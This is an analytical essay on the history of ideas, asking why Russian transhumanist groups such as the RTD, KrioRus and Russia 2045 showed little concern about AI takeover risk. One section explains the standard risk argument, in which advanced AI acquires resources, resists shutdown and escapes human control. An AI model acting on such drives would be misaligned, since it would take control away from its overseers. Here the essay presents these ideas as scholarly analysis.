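# Why post-Soviet transhumanism produced little concern about AI risk

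## Who the post-Soviet transhumanists were

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. Russia has had an organised transhumanist movement since the early 2000s, with a cryonics company, a foundation for research on ageing and a plan to move human minds into artificial bodies. Some transhumanists abroad came to worry that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might escape human control, but very few in Russia did. This difference has several possible explanations, but it also needs checking because it was never total.

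### Transhumanism and cosmism

The anthropologist Anya Bernstein, who interviewed Russian transhumanists in Moscow between 2013 and 2015, describes an international movement that wants a "radical upgrade" of the human being (*Freeze, die, come to life*, 2015). Its Russian branch has cared mostly about not dying. Some members put their hopes in cryonics, which means freezing a dead body or brain in liquid nitrogen until medicine can revive it. Others prefer mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a machine, which Russian sources often call consciousness transfer. The two groups disagree about what a mind is, but both believe in "active evolution", the idea that human nature has no final form and people can steer how it changes. Valeria Pride, who runs the cryonics company KrioRus, said in a 2026 ForkLog interview, *Inside Russia's cryonics industry*, that the human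 being as nature made it is "far from the pinnacle" and that science can and should make people smarter, healthier and immortal.

Russian cosmism is older and more vaguely defined. Scholars in the 1970s applied the label to a mixed group of earlier thinkers who thought humanity should master nature, death and space. The first of them, the Moscow librarian Nikolai Fedorov (1828–1903), never called himself a cosmist. He wanted all people to unite in what he called the Common Task of resurrecting the dead by scientific means, with each generation reviving its own parents, and settling other planets to make room. The label also covers the rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the geologist Vladimir Vernadsky and several religious philosophers. How well these thinkers belong together is debatable. Bernstein cites the historian Michael Hagemeister, who points out that Tsiolkovsky wanted immortality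 only for select humans, while Fedorov included everyone.

It is also unclear how far today's transhumanists descend from the cosmists. They quote the cosmists, but that doesn't show that the cosmists shaped their ideas. In *Философия русского космизма как теоретическая основа современного социально-политического движения трансгуманистов* (on cosmism as the theoretical basis of the transhumanist movement), Krasnikov (2022) notes that the two are alike on the surface and asks whether there is real continuity between them. Bernstein thinks the movement owes as much to the revolution and to socialism, which also treated human beings as something to redesign, as to Russian religious philosophy.

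### From the Fedorov circle to Russia 2045

Post-Soviet transhumanism took shape at the conferences of a religious and philosophical circle whose members did not call themselves transhumanists. The circle had gathered loosely around Svetlana Semenova (1941–2014), who rescued Fedorov's work from obscurity in the 1970s. *Трансгуманизм как общественное движение* ("Transhumanism as a social movement"; Cheremnykh and Gubanov, 2024) dates this "Fedorov movement" from 1993, when Semenova and her daughter Anastasia Gacheva published an anthology of cosmist writing. No headcount of the circle seems to exist. Its members wanted resurrection for everyone, as a Christian duty, and every few years they held a conference called the Fedorov Readings. The circle and the transhumanists stayed friendly but distinct. When Semenova was dying, Pride offered to freeze her free of charge, and Gacheva declined.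 She told Bernstein that her mother wanted "not to be among the elect, but among everyone". The family did let KrioRus keep a sample of Semenova's DNA.

The Russian Transhumanist Movement, or RTD after its Russian initials, formed in 2003 with the Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences and the Russian Philosophical Society as its base. Its public work began with a website called Bessmertie.ru ("immortality"). Danila Medvedev, a futurologist, and Valerija Pride (legal surname Udalova) dominated the movement. OpenExO's *Danila Medvedev*, a speaker's profile, lists him among the founders of Russian transhumanism, and Lifeboat Foundation's *Valerija Udalova (Pride)* lists her as a member of the RTD's coordination council. The RTD wanted immortality and the unlimited development of the person, although its manifesto also had a line about the danger of runaway technology. According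 to Polyakova's *Социальные практики российского трансгуманизма* ("Social practices of Russian transhumanism", 2015), the RTD treated cryonics as the scientific priority and led the field in Russia until 2011.

Cheremnykh and Gubanov rank the RTD second by number of participants, behind only the World Transhumanist Association, an international body with more than 6,000 members. They give no figure for the RTD itself, and the ranking is hard to reconcile with their own count for Russia 2045, which is several times the Association's membership. *Russian Transhumanist Movement*, a wiki article openly hostile to Medvedev and Pride, puts the RTD's active participants at no more than 100, mainly in Moscow. That figure is a guess and, given the article's hostility, may well be low, but it fits the other evidence, in which a small set of people turn up repeatedly in different roles.

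KrioRus is the best example of this overlap. Pride told ForkLog that it grew out of life-extension seminars, where eight people decided in 2006 that they wanted to be frozen one day but found American services too expensive and too far away. (Lifeboat's profile gives 2003 as the founding year, perhaps because Igor Artyukhov, now the firm's director of science, had been storing one patient's brain since then.) Pride became general director and Medvedev chairman. After a long ownership dispute, Pride is now the sole owner. The founders' first aim was to preserve their own relatives cheaply. Pride froze her mother in 2008, and according to Bernstein, almost everyone in the inner circle had a parent, grandparent or cat in liquid nitrogen.

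The company's numbers are more reliable than anyone else's in the movement, because frozen bodies are easy to count. It held 41 people in May 2015 and 106 in 2026, but not all of them are Russian, and a client is not necessarily an activist. Hundreds of people from nearly 20 countries had signed up by 2020, according to The Moscow Times' *Brain freeze Russian firm offers path to immortality for a fee* (2020). Freezing a whole body then cost a Russian $36,000, or nearly four years of the average salary.

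Mikhail Batin's Science for Life Extension Foundation promotes research into ageing rather than cryonics, though Batin supports both. By 2012 it was helping to organise international conferences on ageing. Batin, a businessman who had won a seat in the Kostroma regional legislature in 2004, told Bernstein that death should be considered a curable disease, like cancer. Because a foundation has no members, its funding is a better measure of its size than the number of people involved.

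Russia 2045, known abroad as the 2045 Initiative, began in 2011 and soon overshadowed the other transhumanist groups. Its founder, Dmitry Itskov, who had made his money in online media, wanted to move human minds into artificial bodies by 2045 through a staged "avatar" programme. He hoped the Russian state would adopt the project as a unifying national idea. Scientists who had shown no interest in earlier transhumanists took an interest in Itskov, which Polyakova attributes to the prospect of state funding. One biologist on the movement's panel of experts said scientists came for interesting work, not for profit or immortality. The state support never came, and by 2015 Russian transhumanists were active mostly online.

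Russia 2045 was very large on paper, with 47,701 people in Russia and abroad on 1 February 2024, according to Cheremnykh and Gubanov. Such an exact figure looks like a count of registrations, and there is no way to tell how many of those people did anything further. The expert panel existed at least as a list of names, which included the philosopher of mind David Dubrovsky, the neurophysiologist Alexander Kaplan and Oxford's Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and whose writing did much to define AI risk as a subject.

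These groups did not get on especially well. The cryonicists held that a person is whatever the brain stores, so saving the brain saves the person. Itskov spoke of a soul, doubted that it would stay with a frozen body, and told Bernstein that he would never have himself frozen. Batin called him a "crypto-Buddhist" with dangerous ideas. The Russian Orthodox Church objected to all of them. Many of the transhumanists were libertarians who disliked ethics committees and the slowness of official science, and some wanted to build settlements at sea where no government could stop their experiments.

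"Post-Soviet" here means Russia, and mostly Moscow. KrioRus, Batin's foundation and Itskov's headquarters were all in or near Moscow, as was most of the RTD's activity. There is too little evidence about Ukraine, Kazakhstan or the Baltic states to say whether transhumanists there thought the same way. The term is still more useful than "Russian" because the movement's older members had Soviet educations and points of reference. Pride graduated from the Moscow Physics and Technical Institute in 1984. When she told Bernstein why Russians might be ready for cryonics, she mentioned the space programme and the symposiums on life extension that the gerontologist Lev Komarov organised in the 1970s.

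### What counts as AI risk concern

AI risk concern here means worry that advanced AI could itself escape human control and kill or disempower humanity. It does not include worries about surveillance, misuse or jobs, such as the fear that a government will use AI to read everyone's messages, that criminals will use it for fraud or that employers will use it to replace clerks. Those fears may be well founded, but they are about what people will do with AI they control, and a person can hold all of them while assuming that AI will stay under human control.

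Some Russian statements come closer to concern about AI risk. In 2013 the Orthodox spokesman Vsevolod Chaplin said the main threat to Russia was the appearance of "human bio-robots" who would fight the people God had created. In 2022 Patriarch Kirill warned that transhumanism aims at a surrogate human that could entirely replace the real one. Both men feared that technology threatened humanity's survival, but the beings they feared were altered or imitation humans produced by the transhumanists' own programme. Neither described an AI system that escapes its makers' control, so neither statement expresses concern about AI risk in the sense needed here.

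AI risk is also narrower than existential risk, which covers any danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects, including nuclear war and engineered plagues. A Russian author who writes about existential risk therefore counts as concerned about AI risk only if AI is one of the dangers they discuss. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, clearly counts. Cheremnykh and Gubanov include it in their list of transhumanist bodies abroad and describe its work as identifying and managing potential existential risks from artificial general intelligence.

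### How to measure the gap

One way to gauge the organisations' concern about AI is to read their published aims and see whether AI appears as a danger, as a means to something else, or not at all. These programmes are dated and public, but leaders write them to attract recruits and sponsors, so they may omit members' private worries.

One can also count the people and organisations that worked on AI risk, and the survey by Cheremnykh and Gubanov allows a crude attempt. Of the seven foreign organisations it describes, two deal with the dangers of a particular technology: MIRI and a centre for the responsible use of nanotechnology. None of the four Russian entries (the Fedorov movement, a 1999 research programme called "Life Forever", the RTD and Russia 2045) focuses mainly on such a danger. The survey has few entries, and Cheremnykh and Gubanov chose which to describe, so this count does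 little more than illustrate the method. A proper count would also have to include individuals such as Alexey Turchin, who translated and wrote about AI risk in Russian but would not appear in a list of organisations.

Spending is in some ways the best measure of what people cared about, because they had to choose what to fund. But private patrons seldom publish accounts, and a patron who spent nothing on AI risk may never have received a proposal.

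These figures mean little without comparisons. If Russian transhumanists spent almost nothing on AI risk, we also need to know how much they spent on immortality in the same years and how much transhumanists elsewhere were spending on AI risk.

### The explanations on offer

There are five main explanations for the gap, which could all be true together, and a sixth that would make the others unnecessary.

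- Russian transhumanists saw an advanced machine as a new body for a human person, and so rarely as a separate mind with goals of its own.
- Cosmism gave them faith that humanity, working together, would master whatever it created.
- Soviet science left them with a confidence in planned technology, and with the view that a computer is a tool which extends human thought but cannot think.
- The arguments for AI risk developed in English, and Russians met them late or in fragments.
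- The wealthy men who paid for the movement wanted to live forever, and they paid for that.
- The movement was so small that the shortage of people worried about AI may be chance.

The last of these depends heavily on which estimate of the movement's size one believes. Suppose, for illustration, that one transhumanist in fifty takes up AI risk, in Russia as anywhere else. A movement of 100 active people should then have two who do. If each person decides independently, there is about a 40 per cent chance that it will have one or none, so that result would need little explanation. At the same rate, the 47,701 people of Russia 2045 should include over 950, and finding only a handful would be very strange. The independence assumption is also doubtful. In a circle where everybody knows everybody, people pick up interests from each other, which makes it more likely that the whole group misses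 a subject by accident.

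## What a person must believe to fear AI

Most explanations for why Russian transhumanists worried little about AI suppose that they held some belief that prevented the worry, or had missed some argument for it. To compare these explanations, we need to know what a person must believe to worry about AI. The worry probably doesn't require unusual values. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which examines where opposing experts differ, found that disputes about existential risk are about what AI will do and what the consequences will be, not about which outcomes are desirable. People who had cryopreserved their own parents hardly needed persuading that everyone dying would be bad. If they didn't share the worry, they most likely rejected one of the factual claims behind it or had never encountered those claims.

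### Six beliefs

The argument for AI risk took shape in English in the 2000s and early 2010s, and three texts contain most of it. Yudkowsky (2006) drafted a chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, for an Oxford volume that came out in 2008. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described tendencies he expected in any sufficiently advanced system. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the two central ideas into named theses. To accept the whole argument, a reader has to believe six things:

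1. A machine can have goals of its own.
2. Greater intelligence does not bring better goals.
3. Most goals give a machine reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown.
4. People may fail to keep control of it.
5. The loss would be permanent.
6. People can do something about it now.

A machine can have goals, in the sense used here, without being conscious. Yudkowsky mostly avoids the question of what a machine wants or feels and speaks of an optimisation process, a system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. His example is a friend who drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can predict where they will end up without being able to predict any of the turns. A machine has a goal if it steers events towards some outcome in the same way. Natural selection, which has no mind, also counts as an optimisation process.

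Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so greater intelligence does not bring better goals. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An extremely intelligent machine could therefore care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and Bostrom thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values. He argues that its intelligence might not lead it to see the project as pointless. Even if moral truths exist and move everyone who fully grasps them, a system might plan superbly and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them. The thesis is only about what is possible, though, not how likely it is. Yudkowsky pictures a vast map of possible minds on which humanity occupies a tiny dot, but engineers don't pick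 designs from that map at random, so its size doesn't settle how likely a bad one is.

Omohundro argues that strange goals would not stay harmless. Unless designers explicitly counteract these tendencies, which he calls "drives", a system will try to improve itself, protect its goals from modification, avoid harm to itself and acquire resources. Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, does not depend on an inner urge. A machine that calculates digits of pi will calculate fewer of them if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it places no value on its own survival. Modest goals may not help much. A machine that only has to make 32 paperclips could go on checking for ever that it had made 32, using more resources for each check.

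Bostrom's reasoning works best for a machine with no serious rivals and easy ways to expand, and he admits that competition between equals complicates it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, is more hostile, and takes Omohundro to mean existing kinds of AI. Omohundro's abstract makes the claim only for "sufficiently advanced" systems, which makes it harder to refute but also harder to test.

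Whether people could control such a machine depends partly on how much power intelligence gives. Yudkowsky thinks readers underrate that power because the word "intelligence" makes them compare a professor with an ordinary person, when they should compare a human being with a mouse. He also says a project can fail technically, because the builders misunderstand their own code, or philosophically, because the code works as they intended but they intended the wrong thing. He thinks not knowing how to build a friendly AI isn't fatal as long as the builders recognize their ignorance.

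Permanence matters because people often make a technology safe only after it has gone wrong. *Why They Disagree* finds that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and an opponent disagree about, among other things, whether the historical pattern of countermeasures holds for a risk with no second chance. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) puts less weight than some earlier authors on a sudden leap in AI's abilities and more on systems that seek power. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), his last two premises are that this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers all of humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

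The belief that people can do something now is about people rather than machines. Someone could accept everything else and still conclude that nothing can be done. Yudkowsky had met readers who thought so because a powerful AI could rewrite any constraint in its own code. He replies that the ability to change its goals doesn't give an AI a motive to do so. He wouldn't knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he doesn't now want people to die. This belief is especially important when counting institutions, because a person who lacks it may be frightened but is unlikely to found an institute.

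Few people work through these steps one at a time. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people who work on or study AI. Their opinions fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The 37 per cent who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people overstate catastrophic risks and could always switch off a badly behaved AI. They knew less of the safety literature too. Among all respondents, 63 per cent had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Knowing less about the literature may make people less worried, or people who are already worried may read more of it. The sample makes it hard to tell, because only one in ten of those Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single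 fellowship.

### How extinction became thinkable

Moynihan (2020) argues in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* that the idea that humanity could be lost for good did not exist until a few centuries ago, although people had always told stories about the end of the world. In an interview with Anti-Apocalyptus, a newsletter about global risks, he called apocalypse and extinction "false friends", like words that look alike in two languages but mean different things. An apocalypse delivers a judgement or a revelation and something of value survives it, whereas after an extinction the universe carries on without anyone to find meaning in it.

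Moynihan, a historian of ideas, thinks the main obstacle was the principle of plenitude, the assumption that nature sooner or later realises every possibility. On that view, whatever dies out comes back. Edmond Halley speculated that a comet could destroy every living thing, but he also believed this had already happened several times and that life had returned each time. Even in the nineteenth century, the geologist Charles Lyell thought the iguanodon might one day reappear in the woods. To give up the principle, people had to stop assuming that the universe shares their idea of what ought to exist. Moynihan also credits three new fields. Geology showed that nature has a history, population science made humanity look like one biological species among others, and the mathematics of probability gave people a way to reason about risk.

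He divides the history into four phases. Until about 1600, people believed that value could not be destroyed. For the next two centuries, they accepted that planets could perish but assumed that other planets were inhabited. Between 1800 and 1950, they came to see the universe as mostly empty, and extinction as possible but remote. Nuclear weapons then made extinction a matter of policy. Faith in progress slowed this change. Many Victorians could contemplate the end of the human species calmly because they expected something better to replace it, and a transhumanist could take the same attitude towards machines.

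Russia does not fit this history well. Moynihan credits a Russian, Prince Vladimir Odoevsky, with the first speculation, in 1844, that humanity might destroy itself. He also credits the cosmists Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky with the first calls to escape extinction by leaving the Earth, so readers of cosmism would have encountered the idea of extinction.

Moynihan presents the story as one of growing up, in which a mature civilisation worries about its own end. Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of Moynihan's book, finds a dark history in the same ideas. The disagreement matters here because people who don't worry can look immature in Moynihan's account, which prejudges why they don't. He is more generous in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, where he says that earlier thinkers were no less intelligent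 than people today and that "background assumptions really matter".

### Where each explanation would break the chain

The Soviet view of the computer as a tool that cannot think would block the argument for AI risk at the earliest step, because the later steps assume that machines can have goals. But a goal in Yudkowsky's sense requires less than thought, so a person could deny that computers think and still have to worry about one that reliably steers towards a bad outcome. The tool view isn't uniquely Soviet either. More than a third of the people Field recruited, mainly among authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, held it, and Soviet schooling probably doesn't explain why.

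Cosmist faith in collective progress mainly weakens the belief that humans may fail to control AI. Someone who trusts humanity to master whatever it creates can accept that a machine might have bad goals and resist shutdown, and still expect people to control it. A stronger form of this faith, which holds that reason and goodness grow together, also contradicts the orthogonality thesis. A consistent follower of Fedorov has more reason than most to fear extinction, despite hoping to resurrect the dead, because the Common Task would end if no people remained to carry it out.

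Distance from the English-language debate doesn't refute any of the six beliefs, though someone who had read about intelligent machines but not about instrumental goals might reasonably have been unconcerned. Patrons' interest in immortality doesn't refute them either. At most, it affects the belief that something can be done now, since an activist who sees no money for AI work may decide that there is nothing useful to do. If the movement was simply too small to produce many people worried about AI, its members may have held the same beliefs as transhumanists elsewhere.

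### A machine that can hold a person

People who saw the machine as a vessel for human minds had already accepted much of what a person must believe to fear AI. If a person's mind can run on a machine and go on thinking, planning and wanting things there, then a machine can do all of that. A believer in uploading has therefore accepted that machines can have goals, which many other sceptics don't. An uploader could still deny that a machine can have a mind that it didn't get from a person, but would need some reason why only copies work. The usual argument for uploading doesn't provide one, because its premise is that the mind is a pattern of information and the material that carries it is unimportant.

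There are two ways to hope for an artificial body without conceding that a machine could think. One is to believe that a soul moves into the machine. The body is then new, but the machine itself still doesn't think, and engineers presumably can't manufacture a soul. Itskov spoke in roughly these terms. The other is to hope only for an artificial body around a living brain, which requires no thinking machine. Oddly, the cryonicists, who held that a person is whatever the brain stores, may therefore have come closer than Itskov to conceding that a machine could think.

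Uploading is also relevant to whether an intelligent machine would have good values. Bostrom names inheritance as one way to predict what a superintelligent machine will want, because a faithful copy of a human brain might keep that person's motives even after being enhanced. He advises caution, since the copying or the enhancement could easily corrupt those motives. Even if they survived, they would offer no protection against an AI that a company built from scratch before anyone was uploaded. Someone might want to develop uploading before AI for this reason, but only if they had already noticed the risk from AI.

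The vessel view can draw attention away from the argument for AI risk, but it cannot refute it. Someone who pictures every advanced machine as something that will house a person's mind has no reason to ask what a machine without one would do. If this happened in Russia, the record should show that transhumanists there ignored AI risk rather than argued against it. It should also have been possible to worry them by asking about it directly.

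### A toy calculation

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much one doubtful belief matters. Suppose a person gives each of the six beliefs a probability of 0.8, assuming that the earlier ones are true. The probability that all six are true is then 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. If the person lowers any one of the six to 0.2 and leaves the others alone, the combined probability falls to 0.8⁵ × 0.2, or about 0.07.

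That is a fourfold drop, but 0.07 is still a large chance of losing everything. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* reproduces estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in ten from unaligned AI and about one in 10,000 from all natural causes together. The toy calculation isn't quite comparable, because it also includes the belief that people can help. Even so, someone who saw only a one in five chance that machines could have goals would end up not far from Ord's figure for AI. A person who never mentions the subject either gives a blocked step a probability close to zero or, as seems likelier for most people, never thought the matter through.

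Yudkowsky objects to multiplying probabilities like this at all, and in a post written during the 2016 US primaries he calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination, gave each a probability of 50 per cent and arrived at 2 per cent overall. Once Trump had done the first four, Silver's method implied a 25 per cent chance that he would do the other two, while prediction markets put Trump's chances at 74 per cent.

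Yudkowsky blames three habits. People don't revise the later probabilities enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can push the answer towards zero by listing more steps. The last complaint applies to the toy calculation. Replacing 0.8 with 0.9 throughout gives 0.53, and using 0.95 gives 0.74.

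His worst example was an estimate of whether cryonics will work. Jeff Kaufman, who made the estimate, replied that his figures did depend on the earlier steps, that he had left out other routes because one was by far the most likely, and that he wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. Carlsmith uses the method for AI risk and concedes that it attaches subjective probabilities to imprecise claims. For comparing explanations, the fourfold drop is more useful than either total because it stays the same whatever the other five figures are. It fails only if disaster can happen without the doubtful step, for instance if people willingly hand over control to machines that never had to resist anyone.

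### What each explanation predicts

Each explanation also implies something that evidence could contradict.

| Explanation | What one should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine as vessel | Programmes describe advanced machines as bodies for people and rarely mention AI built from scratch. Members who hope to upload worry less than the rest. | Enthusiasts for uploading in other countries worry a good deal. |
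| Cosmist faith in progress | The closest readers of the cosmists worry least, about AI and about other existential risks. | Committed cosmists write about extinction with alarm. |
| Soviet technocratic optimism | People with Soviet educations worry less than younger ones, and their reason is that machines cannot think. | Soviet scientists took thinking machines seriously. |
| Distance from English-language debate | Concern follows translation, and Russians who read English get there first. | Translations circulate for years with little effect. |
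| Patrons who wanted immortality | Concern appears in unpaid writing but not in the projects that patrons funded. | Groups without patrons are just as silent. |
| A very small movement | The share of active members who worry is about the same as abroad. | The share is far lower than abroad. |

Some of these explanations would be hard to tell apart in practice. Younger Russians are more likely to read English and also more likely to have missed a Soviet education, so a difference between generations would fit both the language and education explanations. People who trained in the Soviet Union but read English easily would make a better test. Before a translation appears, the vessel and language explanations both predict silence. Afterwards, concern should rise among all kinds of transhumanists if language was the obstacle, but mainly among those who never hoped for uploading if that hope was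 the obstacle.

Language can only weakly explain the gap in the RTD's first years, because a Russian translator would have had little to work on. Yudkowsky wrote that as of January 2006 he could find no major works on the global risks of AI to cite. The RTD was then about three years old. There had been informal discussion online, most of it in English.

Field's survey also suggests that access to the literature isn't enough. The respondents were authors at an international conference who could presumably all read English papers, yet most knew next to nothing about instrumental convergence. If Russians were similar, translations would lead only a few people to become concerned, and slowly, so a lag of some years after the first translations wouldn't be strong evidence against the language explanation.

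## What the movement wrote and said about machines

The Russian Transhumanist Movement (RTD) expressed some concern about dangerous technology in its manifesto. In the lines that Cheremnykh and Gubanov quote, the members write that the world is changing so fast, and the "uncontrolled development of supertechnologies" is potentially so dangerous, that everyone has to make a choice. Either people do nothing and humanity dies, or they build a wonderful future together, "including for ourselves".

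The danger described here is existential, but it isn't clearly AI. "Supertechnologies" presumably includes AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering, and the quoted lines don't single out any of them. In the Russian, "uncontrolled" describes the development, so the members seem to have feared undirected progress more than a machine escaping its makers' control. People could have signed this whether they already worried about AI or had never thought about it. The warning was also a reason to join, since the proposed remedy is for more people to take part in building the future. There is no suggestion of delaying a technology or studying how it might go wrong.

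### Thinking machines in 2008

Two of the movement's leaders, Pride and Medvedev (2008), wrote about AI more fully in a philosophy journal. Their article, *Феномен NBIC-конвергенции. Реальность и ожидания* ("The phenomenon of NBIC convergence: reality and expectations"), surveyed the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. It cited estimates that scientists might fully simulate a human brain, including personality and consciousness, by 2030–2040. Pride and Medvedev thought engineers would probably build "strong AI" on the same principles as the brain once cognitive science had explained how it works. Such a system would be able to teach itself, create, work in any field and talk freely with people. They also reported the view that strong AI would be one of the century's two main technological achievements, along with molecular nanotechnology.

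They also argued that the line between thinking and programmed systems was fading. The brain is itself a programmed biological machine, they wrote, and damage to one region or a dose of some chemical can switch off an ability such as recognising faces or setting goals. They suggested that what we call intelligent may only be something unintelligent that has become very complex. This counts against the explanation from Soviet schooling, because Pride had a Soviet technical education and clearly did not regard the computer as a tool that could never think. It also counts against the vessel explanation, because strong AI of this kind would not be anyone's body.

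The passage that comes closest to AI risk is about nanomachines. Pride and Medvedev suggest that people could spread them through the whole volume of the planet and have an AI manage them all. They think NanoShield, a proposed global defence system, could take on more functions until it controlled everything on Earth, from the weather to the chemistry of a single cell. They ask whether anything on such a planet would still count as "nature", but not what the AI would be trying to achieve, which a reader of Yudkowsky would want to know.

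The movement's expectation that humans would merge with AI may explain its lack of concern. Its members foresaw an "exocortex", software that extends a person's thinking, followed by direct links between brain and computer that would make elements of AI part of the human mind, perhaps in the 2020s or 2030s. Meanwhile, humanoid robots with AI would blur the difference between human and robot. People who expect to merge with AI will find it hard to picture a conflict with it, although merging would prevent a conflict only if it happened first.

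### Four bodies and a deadline

Russia 2045's programme had much less room for separate minds. Its main project, Avatar, consisted of four artificial bodies, each with a date. The dates below come from Bernstein, and the last column follows from the descriptions.

| Body | Due | What it is | Whose mind is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2020 | A robot that a person steers through a brain–computer interface | A living person somewhere else |
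| B | 2025 | An artificial body that receives a human brain at the end of life | The owner of the brain |
| C | 2035 | An artificial brain that receives a person's consciousness | The transferred person |
| D | 2045 | A "hologram" body that nobody can touch | The transferred person |

The target date for Body B has passed, and no one has moved into one. For the history of ideas about AI, the missed deadline is less interesting than the last column, which has a person in every row. According to the robotics site Robohub, the project's roadmap set out who would control the avatar at each stage, what body they would control and how. "Control" here meant operating the avatar, as a driver controls a car. Every machine in the roadmap had a person in it, so the roadmap did not cover machines that people might lose control of.

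Timur Shchukin, the movement's coordinator, gave the reasoning behind the programme in the theses of a talk, which the Russian Academy of Sciences' council on the methodology of AI (2012) circulated before a seminar that October. He started from two principles: the same function can run on materials with different physical properties, and the same information can exist in physically different carriers. Applying both to the mind, he concluded that nothing in principle prevents a mind from existing outside biology. This conclusion implies that machines can think. The practical goal was then a "universal carrier" for a particular human personality. The seminar series was about the philosophy of AI, and Shchukin's title included the words "artificial intelligence", but they appear nowhere in the theses themselves.

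Shchukin expected a "singularity crisis" around the middle of the century, when ecological, energy and other problems would tip the world into what the philosopher V. S. Stepin called "dynamic chaos". This would lead either to the ruin of civilisation or to a new stage of development. Machines played no part in the crisis he described. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the same word, "singularity", and the same deadline, but for him, as Robohub explained in a report on the movement's 2013 congress, 2045 is the year when computers overtake the human brain and people may merge with their machines.

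Others around the movement also took existential risk seriously, and they too thought that human beings were its source and that redesigning them was the cure. Dubrovsky, the philosopher of mind on the movement's expert panel, contributed a paper to the same seminar on the biological roots of what he called the anthropological crisis, in which human activity is destroying the Earth's ecosystem at a growing rate. Cheremnykh and Gubanov, who sympathise with moderate transhumanism, blame insatiable consumption, aggression and egoism, and conclude that people must change their own nature if civilisation is to survive.

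The movement's video manifesto, whose text Danaylov (2012) posted on his singularity blog in *2045*, set out a timetable for this. By 2020, android robots would be replacing people in factories and serving in every home, and thought-controlled avatars would be making business trips unnecessary. In 2035, someone would successfully transfer a personality to another carrier for the first time. By 2045–2050, people would no longer tolerate war or violence and would care most about "spiritual self-improvement". The robots in this timetable are servants or bodies for people, and there is no mention that they might become intelligent enough to have goals of their own.

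Itskov did not think that power makes people better. He told Bernstein that "if people become physically immortal without developing consciousness, then anything is permitted". This is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, though Itskov was talking about immortal people rather than intelligent machines. He thought a successful transfer would solve the problem by shocking people into realising that they are more than their bodies, after which they would develop spiritually. Given this reasoning, he would probably have found the argument about machines fairly easy to follow if anyone had put it to him.

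### Bostrom on the list

Bostrom, who could have put it to him, was nominally already part of the movement. Cheremnykh and Gubanov list Bostrom among Russia 2045's experts, along with Russian specialists in neurophysiology, psychology, biochemistry and medical engineering. His *The Superintelligent Will* came out in 2012, when the movement was about a year old. It is therefore difficult to argue that the movement's leaders had no line of contact with the English-language debate.

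Bostrom's presence on the list is weak evidence of any further connection, though. There is no sign that he advised the movement about AI, or that its leaders read what he wrote on the subject. The entry describes him as an Oxford professor and the founder of the World Transhumanist Association, which may be why they wanted him. In the early 2010s his name was valuable to any transhumanist project, whatever its members thought about AI.

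### Counting the roles of machines

The available texts can also be sorted by whether they present machines as vessels that hold a person's mind or brain, tools that do work for people, or agents with minds of their own. The latest text, Itskov's *Sociocultural aspects of discussions about a cybernetic substratum* (2017), defends his project against its Russian critics. The RTD manifesto is left out because the lines quoted from it don't mention machines.

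| Text | Machine as vessel | Machine as tool | Machine as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pride and Medvedev, 2008 | Simulated brains, "digital immortality" | Software that extends thought, AI that runs nanomachines | Strong AI, humanoid robots |
| Shchukin's theses, 2012 | All four avatars | Telepresence and remote control | None |
| Video manifesto, 2012 | Avatars and the bodies that follow them | Android workers and servants | None |
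| Itskov, 2017 | "Cybernetic substrate" for a mind | None | None |

Machines appear as vessels in all four texts, as tools in three and as agents in one. Four texts are too few to support percentages, and three of them come from one organisation. Some of the sorting is also debatable. For example, an AI that manages nanomachines across the whole planet is a tool only as long as it does what people want.

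Leaders of the RTD imagined AI that engineers would build from scratch, while the leaders of Russia 2045 left it out. The vessel explanation therefore fits Itskov's movement well and the RTD rather badly. Pride and Medvedev had the idea of a separate artificial mind, so something else, such as the expected merger or a general confidence in progress, must have kept them from treating it as a danger in their account of strong AI.

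Itskov wrote that critics objected to the project less because they doubted it was feasible than because they disliked it out of cultural habit. His chief example was the philosopher V. A. Kutyrev, who believed that anything artificial destroys what is natural, including culture and humanity. Itskov replied, in part, that culture is itself artificial. He concluded that humanity now had enough experience to choose its direction consciously, provided it united. Neither man was discussing whether an artificial mind would do what its makers wanted. If the objections Itskov chose to answer were representative, his Russian opponents were not pressing that question either.

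### At the congresses

Russia 2045 also brought together people who might have raised AI risk. In April 2013 it held a conference in Belgorod with the Academy's council on AI methodology, among others. According to the conference report in *Философские науки* ("Philosophical Sciences"), the central theme was the technological transformation of human beings that many scientists expect by mid-century. The movement held its second international congress in New York that June. A Russian review, *О новой стратегии развития человечества* ("On a new strategy for the development of humanity", 2013), lists the congress's subjects as android robots, brain–computer interfaces, neural prostheses and research on the brain and consciousness.

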